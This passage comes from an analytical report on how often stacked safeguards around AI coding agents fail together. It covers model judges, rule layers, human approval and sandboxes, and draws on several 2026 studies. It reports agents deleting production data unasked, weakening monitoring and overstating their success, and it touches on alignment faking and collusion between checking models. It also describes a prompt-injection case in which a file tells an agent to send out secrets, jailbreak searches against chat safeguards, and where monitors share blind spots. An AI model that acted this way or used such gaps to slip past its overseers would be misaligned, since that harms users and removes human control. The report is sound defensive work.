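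The experiment covered one problem and fairly short programs, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for all software. They concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it was useless. Some proponents of the technique criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work. Butler and Finelli later argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need. Overlap between misses is much easier to measure when controls miss several percent of dangerous actions, and researchers have begun to measure it for AI safeguards.

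Language models have made it easier to produce many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with N-version programming again. Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that two 2026 preprints repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents as the programmers and found substantial common failures. But those failures were in software that agents wrote, and the failures of controls around an agent may overlap more or less.

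### Which layers earn credit

Safety engineers often picture this problem with the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason made popular. Each protection is a slice of cheese, its weaknesses are holes, and an accident happens when holes in every slice line up. Multiplying miss rates means assuming that the holes in each slice are placed independently of the holes in the others, but common causes and hard cases put holes in the same place. The model makes the danger easy to understand but doesn't show how to calculate how often the holes line up.

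Layer-of-protection analysis, a method from the chemical industry, deals with overlap by restricting which protections an analyst may count. The analyst multiplies how often a dangerous event begins by the failure probability of each independent protection layer. To qualify, a layer must be able to stop the accident by itself, must not depend on any other counted layer, and must keep working whatever started the event. Suppose a pressure surge occurs once every ten years and two shutdown systems each fail 10% of the time. If the systems are independent, the analyst expects an accident once in 1,000 years. If both rely on the same pressure sensor, they count as one layer, and the estimate becomes once in 100 years.

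The rule guards against double counting, but it gives a second layer either full credit or none. If two layers each miss 10% and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, the combined miss rate is 4.6%. The rule would put it at 1% with full credit for both layers, or 10% with credit for only one. A search for shared sensors or software would also not reveal that two otherwise separate layers do poorly on the same hard cases.

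By this standard, Claude Code's file and network limits would not count as separate safeguards against data theft, because each can depend on the other for its protection. The requirement that a safeguard withstand the initiating event matters particularly for prompt injection, where the event is hostile text that the agent reads. OpenAI's Guardian reviewer also reads tool outputs, so the text that misled the agent could mislead Guardian too.

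### Layers that see different information

Anthropic withholds tool results from Claude Code's classifier to avoid that problem. In one of Anthropic's examples, a file tells the agent to send the project's secrets to a web address for "validation". The agent may believe this explanation, but the classifier sees only an attempt to send secrets to an outside address, which the user did not request.

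The injection probe, by contrast, scans tool results but doesn't judge the agent's actions. A successful attack must therefore get past the probe and then lead the agent to make a tool call that the classifier, which never saw the hostile text, still judges safe and consistent with the user's request. Anthropic concludes that the two layers "compound" and that getting past both is significantly harder than getting past either alone. It makes a similar case for combining the classifier with a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, since bad intentions that don't show in a model's reasoning may still show in its actions, and vice versa.

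This is a good argument that one common cause has been weakened, but it does not show that ρ is zero. Anthropic's account gives miss rates for the classifier but none for the probe and classifier together. An injected action that closely resembles the user's task could be hard for the agent to resist and for the classifier to recognise. The design also helps less with overeager actions, because the agent and the classifier both rely on the user's message and can misread a vague one in the same way.

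Training may also give the agent and its reviewer similar blind spots. Anthropic's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time of that account, so it came from the same model family as the agent. Ghanem argues that even separate teams or vendors no longer guarantee independent errors, because their models may have learned from much of the same public data. His version of Eckhardt and Lee's model lets difficulty differ between the system that makes an error and the one that checks for it. The joint failure rate is then the product of the two average rates plus the covariance between their difficulties. If the cases that are hard for one are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than multiplication predicts.

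Fixed-rule checks are promising to pair with a model because they don't rely on patterns learned from training data. Ghanem limits this advantage to the kinds of fault that the rules cover. He also treats independence as a property of a particular pair rather than of either member. For instance, a human reviewer loses some independence from a model by reading its verdict before forming an opinion. More broadly, Ghanem hypothesizes that models from a shared background will fail together when they write, defend and test software, but nobody had directly tested this across all three roles.

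### Shared weaknesses in how models are trained

In an October 2025 paper, Dung and Mai examined which conditions might defeat several AI safety techniques at once. They took seven techniques and seven possible failure modes and judged from the literature which techniques each failure mode would threaten. The failure modes include a model pretending during training to share its developers' goals, and collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other.

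Five of the seven failure modes apply to all three techniques that fit most easily into current training. One rewards a model according to human ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to a model that learns to behave well in training but acts dangerously in unfamiliar situations. Dung and Mai found less overlap between the failure modes of debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, and those of representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. They recommend more research on combining the two.

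They also argue that a less reliable technique can be the better addition if it fails in different circumstances. Suppose an existing layer misses 10% of dangerous actions. If a second layer misses only 5%, but the first layer misses all of those too, the two together still miss 5%. A second layer that misses 20%, independently of the first, would bring the joint miss rate down to 2%.

The analysis can identify worrying conditions, but it can't be used to estimate how strongly failures are correlated. Dung and Mai count anything that creates a non-negligible chance of failure as a failure mode, so two techniques may share one and still fail on different occasions. They also focused on general failure modes, which are the most likely to affect many techniques, so the overlap in their table partly reflects that choice. Some entries are open to dispute even within the paper. In the table, iterated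 amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into pieces for weaker models, is marked as free of both deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. Dung and Mai describe the analysis as exploratory and uncertain.

The table also leaves out monitoring and other controls that operate after training, so it does not show how much a sandbox and a classifier overlap. It is still relevant to stacks in which one model reviews another, because developers may have trained both with the same techniques. If training failed in the same way for both, the agent might attempt more dangerous actions just as its reviewer became worse at catching them. Exposure and the miss rate would then rise together, and an estimate based on their values during normal behaviour would be too low.

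## Measured overlap between stacked controls

Two studies from 2026 ran several AI safeguards on the same cases and counted how often they failed together. One tested checks on agents' actions, and the other tested safeguards around chat models.

### Five checks on the same agent actions

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Chenglin Yang (2026) ran five checks on 1,119 labelled agent actions, such as shell commands and cloud operations. Of these, 560 were labelled dangerous enough to block, 379 harmless, and 180 as needing only a warning. Yang left the warning group out of the error counts. One check was a rule layer, which compares the text of an action with fixed patterns. The other four were model judges, which are language models that read an action and return a verdict, much as Claude Code's action classifier does. The judges were Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and one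 OpenAI model.

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions (10.5%), Sonnet missed 95 (17.0%) and the rule layer missed 75 (13.4%). An action counts as caught here if the check flagged it for human review.

| Pair | Missed by both | Predicted if independent | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 5.2% | 1.1% | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 7.7% | 1.8% | 1.28 |
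| Opus and Sonnet | 8.8% | 1.8% | 1.21 |
| Rules and Haiku | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.94 |
| Rules and Opus | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 1.8% | 2.3% | 2.13 |

Adding Haiku to Opus cut misses from 59 to 29, while adding the rule layer instead cut them to 7. Multiplying the individual miss rates roughly predicted the misses for a rule layer with a judge, but underestimated them for two judges by a factor of four or five.

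The last column is Yang's measure of how much a stack benefits from its layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the layers' miss rates)

For two layers, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their miss rates. If they fail independently, n is exactly 2. Haiku and Opus have the same miss rate, so the geometric mean is also 10.5%, and

n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = (−2.96) / (−2.25) ≈ 1.32

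The two judges together are as effective as 1.32 independent layers of the same quality. The correlation between their misses is about 0.43, close to the 0.4 in the previous section's worked example.

Two layers with equal miss rates have an n of 1 if they miss exactly the same actions. With unequal rates, the minimum n is above 1. Yang also tried a second rule engine that missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions. Pairing it with any of the judges would give an n of at least 1.83 even if the engine caught nothing that the judge missed, so the measured values of 1.91 to 1.97 are weak evidence about independence. For the pairs in the table, the minimum is at most 1.12.

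The rule layer comes from AgentTrust, a checkpoint for agents' tool calls that Yang described in *AgentTrust* (May 2026) and revised in a second report of the same name (June 2026). The May version sends an action to its judge only when the rules can't classify it with confidence, so the judge never reviews actions that the rules confidently but wrongly allow. In the October study, every check examined every action. A team would have to do the same to get the low joint miss rates in the table, but this can raise the false-alarm rate. When Yang had the judge review everything the rules had not blocked, AgentTrust's false-alarm rate rose from 2.3% to 9.0%.

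### Judges from different vendors

Using a second judge from another company did little to prevent shared misses here. When requests for review counted as catches, the OpenAI judge missed only eight dangerous actions, and Haiku missed six of those eight. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared about one.

Pairs that included the OpenAI judge had an n of 1.40 to 1.57, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models. Part of that advantage came from the OpenAI judge's tendency to request review, and Yang had no record of which model version had answered. Yang therefore added a DeepSeek judge and logged the model version on every call. Pairs of the DeepSeek judge with each of the other four judges had an n of 1.31 to 1.43, roughly the same as pairs of Claude models. The DeepSeek judge had an n of 1.84 when paired with the rule layer.

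Some of the overlap comes from actions that are hard for every judge, but Yang could not determine how much. Estimates ranged from 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which other layers Yang used to score difficulty and how reviews were counted. The cause of the rest has not been established. Among actions of similar difficulty, two judges were less likely to both miss an action if its command was disguised. This result, the opposite of what Yang suspected, rests on very few joint misses.

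Judges from different companies may well make similar mistakes. All of Yang's judges read the same text of each action, so changing the vendor gave the stack no new information. Ghanem adds that vendors may build on the same base models and tune them against the same test suites. He also cites research in which models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable, which would make the most capable judges the least useful to combine.

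A similar pattern appears in ordinary language tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, and by a standard formula the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. In this case, the fact that some sentences are hard for every model explained little of the shortfall. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed, and sentences that divide people may not be the ones that confuse models. A majority vote also differs from a stack in which any layer can block an action.

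### What a layer adds to the others

A layer's miss rate on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to a stack. Yang took each possible trio of the four judges and added either the fourth judge or the rule layer. With reviews counted as misses, and each action counted once for every trio that missed it, the rule layer caught 86 actions that the trios had missed and the fourth judge caught 22, even though the rule layer alone had a higher miss rate than three of the four judges. The very weak second rule engine still caught 9.

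Yang then gave the rule layer extra rules for cloud systems. The layer's own miss rate fell by 20%, but the stack caught nothing more, because the judges already caught every action that the new rules stopped. The rule layer also looked less independent. On the cloud actions, with reviews counted as misses, its n with the OpenAI judge fell from 1.96 to 1.71, although joint misses did not change. A team would have wrongly concluded that the stack had got worse if it tracked only n, or improved if it tracked only the rule layer's miss rate. Yang cautions against generalising from this result, which depends on one set of rules and fewer than twenty newly caught actions.

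The rule layer also did badly on types of action that its rules covered poorly. It missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of two collections, but 52.9% in a third, which involved cloud services, access management and automated software builds. Even if its misses there were independent of the judge's, it would let through about half of the dangerous actions that the judge missed. In a collection that the rules did cover, a rule layer with a judge beat two judges in all 12 of Yang's comparisons, with reviews counted as misses, but it beat them in only one of the 12 on the cloud collection.

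Yang's June report explains why writing more rules may not solve this. A rule can recognise a command that is dangerous in almost any setting, such as one that deletes an entire disk. But an engineer who reads a stored password to repair a service may issue the same command as a thief who reads it to break in. The report's extra cloud rules raised accuracy on the cloud collection from 48% to 56%, but left it unchanged in the categories where harmful and harmless actions look alike. Accuracy on database actions, for instance, stayed at 29%, compared with 86% for a strong judge. The rules and the judges were therefore good at different things, which probably explains much of why they made different mistakes.

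### Whether a request for review counts as a catch

Checks sometimes refer an action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. The OpenAI judge did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, the rule layer for 3, and the Claude judges for 2 to 17 each. Yang calculated every result twice, once counting these referrals as catches and once as misses, and lists five conclusions that changed.

| Result | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
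|---|---|---|
| OpenAI judge's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation of its misses with those of the Claude judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Further actions it caught when added to the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| n for its pairs with Claude judges | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Yang calls all five reversals, although some are better described as smaller versions of the same result. The first is the most serious. The OpenAI judge is by far the most accurate of the four under one rule but about as accurate as the others under the other rule. Its lead came from passing more of the difficult decisions to someone else, not from recognising danger better. The study included no person to make those decisions.

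In a real stack, the judge's escalation prevents harm if a careful reviewer refuses the request, but not if the reviewer approves it without reading or the agent runs unattended and the software treats the request as permission. An estimate should therefore include a separate miss rate for the human reviewer instead of assuming that every escalation is a catch.

### How firmly the rule result holds

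Yang detected no dependence between misses by rules and misses by judges, but did not show that the two fail independently. Before collecting the final data, Yang set the standard that a miss by one layer should change the odds of a miss by the other by no more than a factor of two in either direction. None of the four rule-and-judge pairs met this standard, and three had too little data to meet it whatever the result. The 1.3% joint rate for rules with Opus rests on seven actions, and Yang's interval for that pair corresponds to a true rate between about 0.5% and 2.6%.

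Miss rates were much less stable than overlap. During the main collection, another version of Opus answered 50 of 112 batches. When Yang repeated the collection with fixed versions, an older Sonnet missed only 21 dangerous actions instead of 95, but raised 76 false alarms on the 379 harmless actions instead of 4. Even so, with reviews counted as misses, pairs of judges scored between 1.20 and 1.37, and a rule layer with a judge scored between 1.88 and 2.18, close to the original ranges. An old miss rate may therefore be badly wrong after a model update, even if assumptions about overlap still hold.

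Small details of a test can also change the rates. Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges because it might give away the label. On the cloud collection, the DeepSeek judge missed 5 of the 87 dangerous actions when the descriptions were hidden and none when they were included.

The rule layer and the judges overlapped more on another team's data. Yang ran the rule layer and the three Claude judges on 558 risky shell scripts from the public collection RedCode-Exec. With reviews counted as misses, the rule layer missed 77% of the scripts and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, the rule-and-judge pairs scored between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own collections. Pairs of judges overlapped even more, scoring 0.11 to 0.19. Yang's own collections come from the same project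 as the rule layer, so the near-independence found there may be more favourable than is typical.

None of the actions came from an attacker adapting to the stack. An attacker who can try repeatedly will look for the few dangerous actions that both layers miss, rather than send a representative mixture.

### Three kinds of joint failure in a chat model

Alotaibi and Ahmed did include such an attacker, although the safeguards they studied protect chat models from harmful requests. The seven safeguards were two filters for unusual text, two probes that read the model's internal activity, a separate guard model, an added instruction to refuse harmful requests, and a method that takes a vote over altered copies of a request. They tested these safeguards on two older open models, Vicuna-7B and the more resistant Llama-2-7B. They used two kinds of automated search to look for prompts that would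 get harmful answers to 100 test requests, and a grading model to judge the answers.

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that earlier work had confused three different quantities.

| Quantity | How to measure it | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | Attack each safeguard separately and compare which of the 100 requests succeed | Are two safeguards weak on the same kinds of request? |
| Same input | Run every safeguard on the same prompts | Does one prompt get past both? |
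| Assembled stack | Attack all the safeguards running together | How often does the whole stack fail? |

The two-layer formula in the previous section requires the same-input quantity. Yang was also able to measure this because every check received the same actions.

On Vicuna, the same-behaviour correlations for the fifteen pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same search three times against Vicuna with no safeguards. The results of those runs had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another, largely because some requests were easy to get answered every time and others were not. No pair of safeguards exceeded this baseline by more than 0.03, and the baseline itself varied by 0.09 between runs. The experiment therefore gave no evidence that any two safeguards shared a weakness of their own. It did not show that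 they were independent either, since their correlations were well above zero.

Measuring the baseline requires several runs and an attack that succeeds fairly often. On Llama-2 without safeguards, the search succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests, and the baseline correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. A result that looked clear after two runs disappeared when Alotaibi and Ahmed added a third.

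The same-input quantity comes from running 800 prompts from the searches through every safeguard and through the undefended model. On Vicuna, one of the filters and one of the probes had a correlation of 1 with each other and with having no safeguard, but only because neither blocked any prompts. On Llama-2, the other probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, yet the outcomes were almost the same as without it, because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. A high block rate can therefore mean that the attacks were weak, just as a gate can look effective when the coding agent would have held back anyway.

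### Why the assembled stack did worse than predicted

A developer who has tested each safeguard separately might estimate the stack's failure rate as the share of requests that got past every safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with the results of direct attacks on the assembled stack, using three runs of 100 requests each.

| Stack | Estimate from separate tests | Measured attack success | Strongest safeguard alone |
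|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Vicuna, without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Llama-2, all seven | 0.3% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Llama-2, without the guard model | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

The guard model stopped nearly every attack in this test, so too few got through the two complete stacks for a useful comparison. Without the guard model, the estimate was clearly too low on both models. On Vicuna, the separate tests implied that the stack would improve on the strongest safeguard by about 17 percentage points, but the measured improvement was about 7. On Llama-2, the six safeguards together did no better than the best one alone. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled on Vicuna beat its stronger member.

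Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards and to the attacker searching against the whole stack. Chance probably contributes too, because the estimate counts a request only if every separate search succeeded on it, so one unlucky search can exclude a request that the attacker could have succeeded on. This would happen even without safeguards. The search succeeded on 74% of requests against undefended Vicuna, and with a correlation of 0.62 between runs, the two-layer formula implies that two runs would both succeed on only about 67%. The two text filters, one of the four pairs, blocked 0 and 7 of the 800 shared prompts, so they had little opportunity to interact. Their estimate was still only 65%, compared with a measured rate of 72%.

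The size and even the direction of the error can depend on the experiment. In the August version of the study, the separate tests predicted that 19% of requests would get past the six safeguards, but the direct search found none. For the November revision, which supplies the figures in the table, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each search three times, each with its own random seed, after discovering that searches in an earlier version had shared seeds. They conclude in both versions that separate tests could not predict how the stack would perform.

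Undefended Vicuna refused 8 of 100 harmless requests. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 of the requests were refused by at least one of them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Two of the safeguards change what the model reads or how it answers, and together they can trigger refusals that neither causes alone. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, the stack refused 398.

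The second kind of search changed which safeguard looked best. The guard model let through 3% of attacks from the first search and 19% from the second, even though the second tried only about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. Against every other safeguard, the second search did worse than the first. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a figure for overlap or strength applies only to a particular combination of stack, attacker and model.

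### Mixing kinds of control around a coding agent

Yang advises choosing layers that work in different ways and then testing the assembled stack. For a team that already has one model reviewer, the results suggest adding well-matched rules before a second reviewer. A risk estimate that treats a second reviewer as fully independent is probably several times too low. An estimate can treat rules as close to independent only for the kinds of action they were written for, and only if someone has tested them on those actions. Claude Code's deny rules, for example, depend on what each user or company chose to forbid, so Yang's 13.4% can't be used as their miss rate.

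Controls that work differently can still miss the same kinds of attack. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared three small classifiers for detecting prompt injection with a general language model given the same task. All four did worst on the same category of attack, and the language model missed 80.5% of the attacks in that category. *AgentBouncer* (2026) points out that rules and model judges both read the proposed tool call, so both can miss harm that appears only when a harmless-looking script runs.

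A sandbox acts at that later point, so it is a promising complement to both. But Yang measured overlap only between rules and model judges. A team cannot assume that a sandbox is nearly independent of the rules too, because its settings can interact with them. In *ParseGap* (2026), Codex's read-only sandbox prevented lasting file changes in all 116 cases from three test sets, but when the testers combined it with allow rules, 61 of the same cases ran without confinement. A joint miss rate calculated from the two controls' separate results would have been zero.

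The percentages from the chat study do not carry over to coding agents. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested single exchanges with two small models, where the harm was text, and they state that their results do not cover prompt injection or longer conversations. The false-refusal figures don't carry over either, because a refused chat request goes unanswered, while a coding agent may respond to a block by trying another command.

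Their experimental controls are more widely useful. A team testing a coding agent can run the same tasks with the safeguards off, repeat the runs to measure how much results vary by chance, and attack the stack in the configuration the team will use. Based on Yang's study, the team also needs to record the model version on every call and report separately the actions that the stack left for a person to decide.

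## Human approval, user settings and recorded incidents

When an action needs a person's approval, the outcome depends on how carefully that person reads the request. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that 1,053 paid testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands that appeared among their permission prompts. Claude Code's action classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

### One planted command per tester

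Anthropic hired the testers, all professionals, through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text in one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm.

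The published counts include each reviewer's total and the commands that only one of the two blocked. Subtraction gives the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers missed 86.4% of the 1,053 commands, and the classifier missed 11.0%. Both missed the same 110 commands, or 10.4%. If their misses were independent, both would be expected to miss about 100 commands, or 9.5%, which is only about ten fewer than the actual number.

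The testers' misses still overlapped somewhat with the classifier's. The testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5.2% of those it missed. That 5.2% is 6 commands, where independence would predict about 16, so some commands were probably hard for both. But the overlap mattered much less than the testers' low detection rate. Fully independent testers with the same miss rate would still have let 100 commands past both checks, while testers who caught half the commands, again independently of the classifier, would have let 58 through.

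The correlation between the two sets of misses is about 0.09, but that low value is not reassuring in itself, because miss rates this far apart cannot have a correlation above about 0.14. A tester checking everything the classifier allowed would have cut the classifier's misses from 116 to 110, assuming the tester behaved the same way in that role. Yang's model judges had the opposite problem, since they detected well but their misses overlapped heavily.

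Anthropic does not report how many different commands the testers saw. If many testers saw the same few commands, one or two difficult ones could account for most of the 110, and the table would contain much less information about overlap than 1,053 separate cases would.

### Attention over a long session

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline is a difference between people who saw it early and other people who saw it late. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the two groups could also have differed in other ways.

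Even testers who saw the command early missed it about 83% of the time. Showing fewer prompts would therefore probably help, but on this evidence it would not make routine approval a strong layer. Auto mode does reduce prompts. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories for Anthropic, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

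People seem to pay more attention to some approval requests than to others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that difference must arise because users can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger. The plan rejections still show that users are willing to say no.

A person who sees an escalation prompt because the classifier has blocked three actions in a row has a reason for suspicion that the testers lacked. The 86.4% is a reasonable starting point for the miss rate on routine prompts, but the study did not measure how people respond after a series of blocks.

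### Limits of the tester study

The testers had nothing to lose if a command ran, so they may have read less carefully than a developer whose own customer database was at risk. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than a developer at the end of a working day. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

The planted commands also gave people little chance to use their main advantage, knowing what they meant by a request, because the commands were clearly dangerous in any setting. Most of the classifier's misses in Anthropic's March test came from misjudging whether the user had consented to an action. A user who reads the approval prompt may do much better on those actions than the testers did here.

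Block rates are also incomplete without false-alarm rates, because a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this study. The classifier had blocked only 0.4% of ordinary calls in March, so it probably did not reach its 89% block rate by refusing indiscriminately.

Anthropic commissioned the study and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so the company had an interest in the result. It has released summary counts but no full account of the commands or how it chose them. Modest design flaws could not explain a gap as large as 13.6% against 89%, at least for obvious dangers among routine prompts. The exact percentages are less certain, especially since outside testers using vague maintenance requests found far higher miss rates for auto mode.

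The same announcement still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is consistent with the study if carefully reviewing a few important actions differs from clicking through dozens of prompts. The testers clicked through prompts, so their results can't show how much a team gains from careful review.

### What approval rates and settings show

Anthropic said in March that users approve 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. Most prompts are for safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't show how often users miss dangerous ones. If one prompt in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, and someone who approved everything without reading would approve 100%. A rate of 97% is therefore consistent with both careful and careless reviewing. The evidence that people overlook dangers comes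 from the planted commands.

Users' settings are easier to interpret, since they determine which commands anyone checks. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command. Another 43% allow a whole script interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python. This is nearly as permissive, because a script can do almost anything a shell command can.

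Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with an allow rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly half of users had effectively exempted the shell from approval in manual mode; otherwise, about a quarter had. The share with some shell rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

Other users turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks. Over a longer period, 62% of users had either used that mode or chosen not to be asked again about a shell command. Someone who did either once in a test project counts the same as someone who does it every day, so the 62% is less useful for an estimate than the share of sessions.

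Some teams add restrictions instead. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, forbid the most dangerous commands outright, including those that delete whole folders. At Garner Health, a healthcare company, an engineering manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou at Nuro built a hook that sent each action to a small model, approved the routine 90% and passed sensitive actions to a person. Anthropic selected these customers for publication, so they probably take more care over their settings than the average user.

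### How loosened settings reduce coverage

In bypass mode, neither the user nor the classifier reviews the agent's commands. Every dangerous attempt in these sessions counts as a miss unless a hook or sandbox stops it, however well the classifier performs in other sessions.

The cost can be illustrated by combining the 25% figure with the miss rates from the tester study. Suppose that dangerous attempts are spread evenly across sessions, and that no hook or sandbox stops any of them. If the classifier reviews the other three-quarters of sessions, the joint miss rate is

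0.25 + 0.75 × 0.11 ≈ 33%

This is three times the classifier's own rate. If people review those sessions instead, the joint miss rate is about 90%, compared with 86% when people review everything. Lost coverage therefore raises the miss rate more when the bypassed control is effective.

The even spread is an assumption, and it could be wrong in either direction. Some developers may bypass checks only on a disposable machine that holds nothing valuable. Others may do so for long unattended jobs, which give the agent more opportunities to go wrong. The 25% also reflects only how sessions start, so it leaves out users who switch to the bypass mode later.

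Broad allow rules have a similar effect in manual mode. Auto mode suspends the broadest ones, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when a session touches production systems and verifies each tool call by hand. If a user did the same but had forgotten about a broad rule, leaving auto mode would bring that rule back into force. The riskiest commands could then run without a prompt just when the user meant to inspect every command.

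The June figures predate 14 August, when auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, except for users who had already chosen another mode. The new default should have raised coverage among people who never changed their settings. Users who had already chosen bypass mode kept it, and their sessions may be the ones that most need checking.

The mode can affect how many dangerous actions agents attempt, as well as the share that is caught. Anthropic says that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests. They may simply be heavier users. But if auto mode leads people to give agents more work, it probably also leads to more dangerous attempts per month, even if each task is no riskier. A 25% increase in attempts would still matter much less than the difference between an 86% miss rate and an 11% one.

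### Harm in flagged production sessions

Test results don't measure how often serious harm happens in ordinary use, so Anthropic looked for evidence in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

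One scale measured the severity of harm.

| Severity | Meaning | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible and confined to the local workspace | Overwriting a scratch file |
| 7 | Serious harm to a production system | Deleting rows from a production database |
| 10 | Irreversible harm to the whole company | Leaking all of its source code |

The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Grading the two separately matters because a user may have good reason to delete production data, and an agent that deletes it on request has done nothing unauthorised.

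Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. Manual sessions also had the higher rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages cannot serve as base rates because they cover only sessions already flagged as suspicious. Most sessions were presumably never flagged, so the share of all manual sessions with serious harm is probably far below 6.3%. The pipeline may also have missed some harmful sessions, which would be absent from both percentages.

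Selection can also distort the comparison between modes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode has 100,000 sessions and the pipeline flags 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. At the published percentages, 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode would then have more harmful sessions overall, despite its lower percentage. Anthropic does not say what triggers a flag or what share of each mode's sessions it flagged, so readers cannot rule this out from the published figures.

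People also choose a mode to suit the work. If many developers do as Kunsman does and switch to manual approval for production systems, manual sessions will contain more production-level accidents even when people review those sessions well. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, so its users had chosen it. The comparison is consistent with the tester study, which makes it somewhat more persuasive, but on its own it is weak evidence that auto mode caused the lower rate.

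The severity scale is also of limited use in an estimate. Its numbers rank harms but don't measure the size of the loss, and nothing suggests that a 10 is only 43% worse than a 7, so averaging the scores and multiplying by a frequency would give a meaningless total. It makes more sense to count how often harm reaches a given level, as Anthropic does with 7 and above, and to estimate the loss at each level separately.

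### Rates from sessions that nobody had flagged

Transluce, an AI research organisation, started from whole collections of sessions instead. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a language model to check about 8,600 real coding sessions for agents that weakened monitoring or review without permission and agents that overstated their success. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own work. A case counted as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent or had significant consequences, such as destruction that was hard to reverse.

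| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening monitoring or review | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overstating success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

These rates measure exposure better than the flagged-session figures because the denominator includes uneventful sessions. However, they describe only the sessions in each collection, and the rates differ widely between the two. A company with 10,000 sessions would expect about 190 severe cases of weakened review using the SWE-chat rate, but almost none using Transluce's own rate. Zhang also warns against using these data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of tasks.

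The rates are useful mainly as evidence that exposure varies greatly between groups of users, even when the method of counting stays the same. They do not measure how often agents make dangerous tool calls, because an agent may falsely report a finished task without damaging anything, or delete a database and report it honestly.

### Unintended actions on real websites

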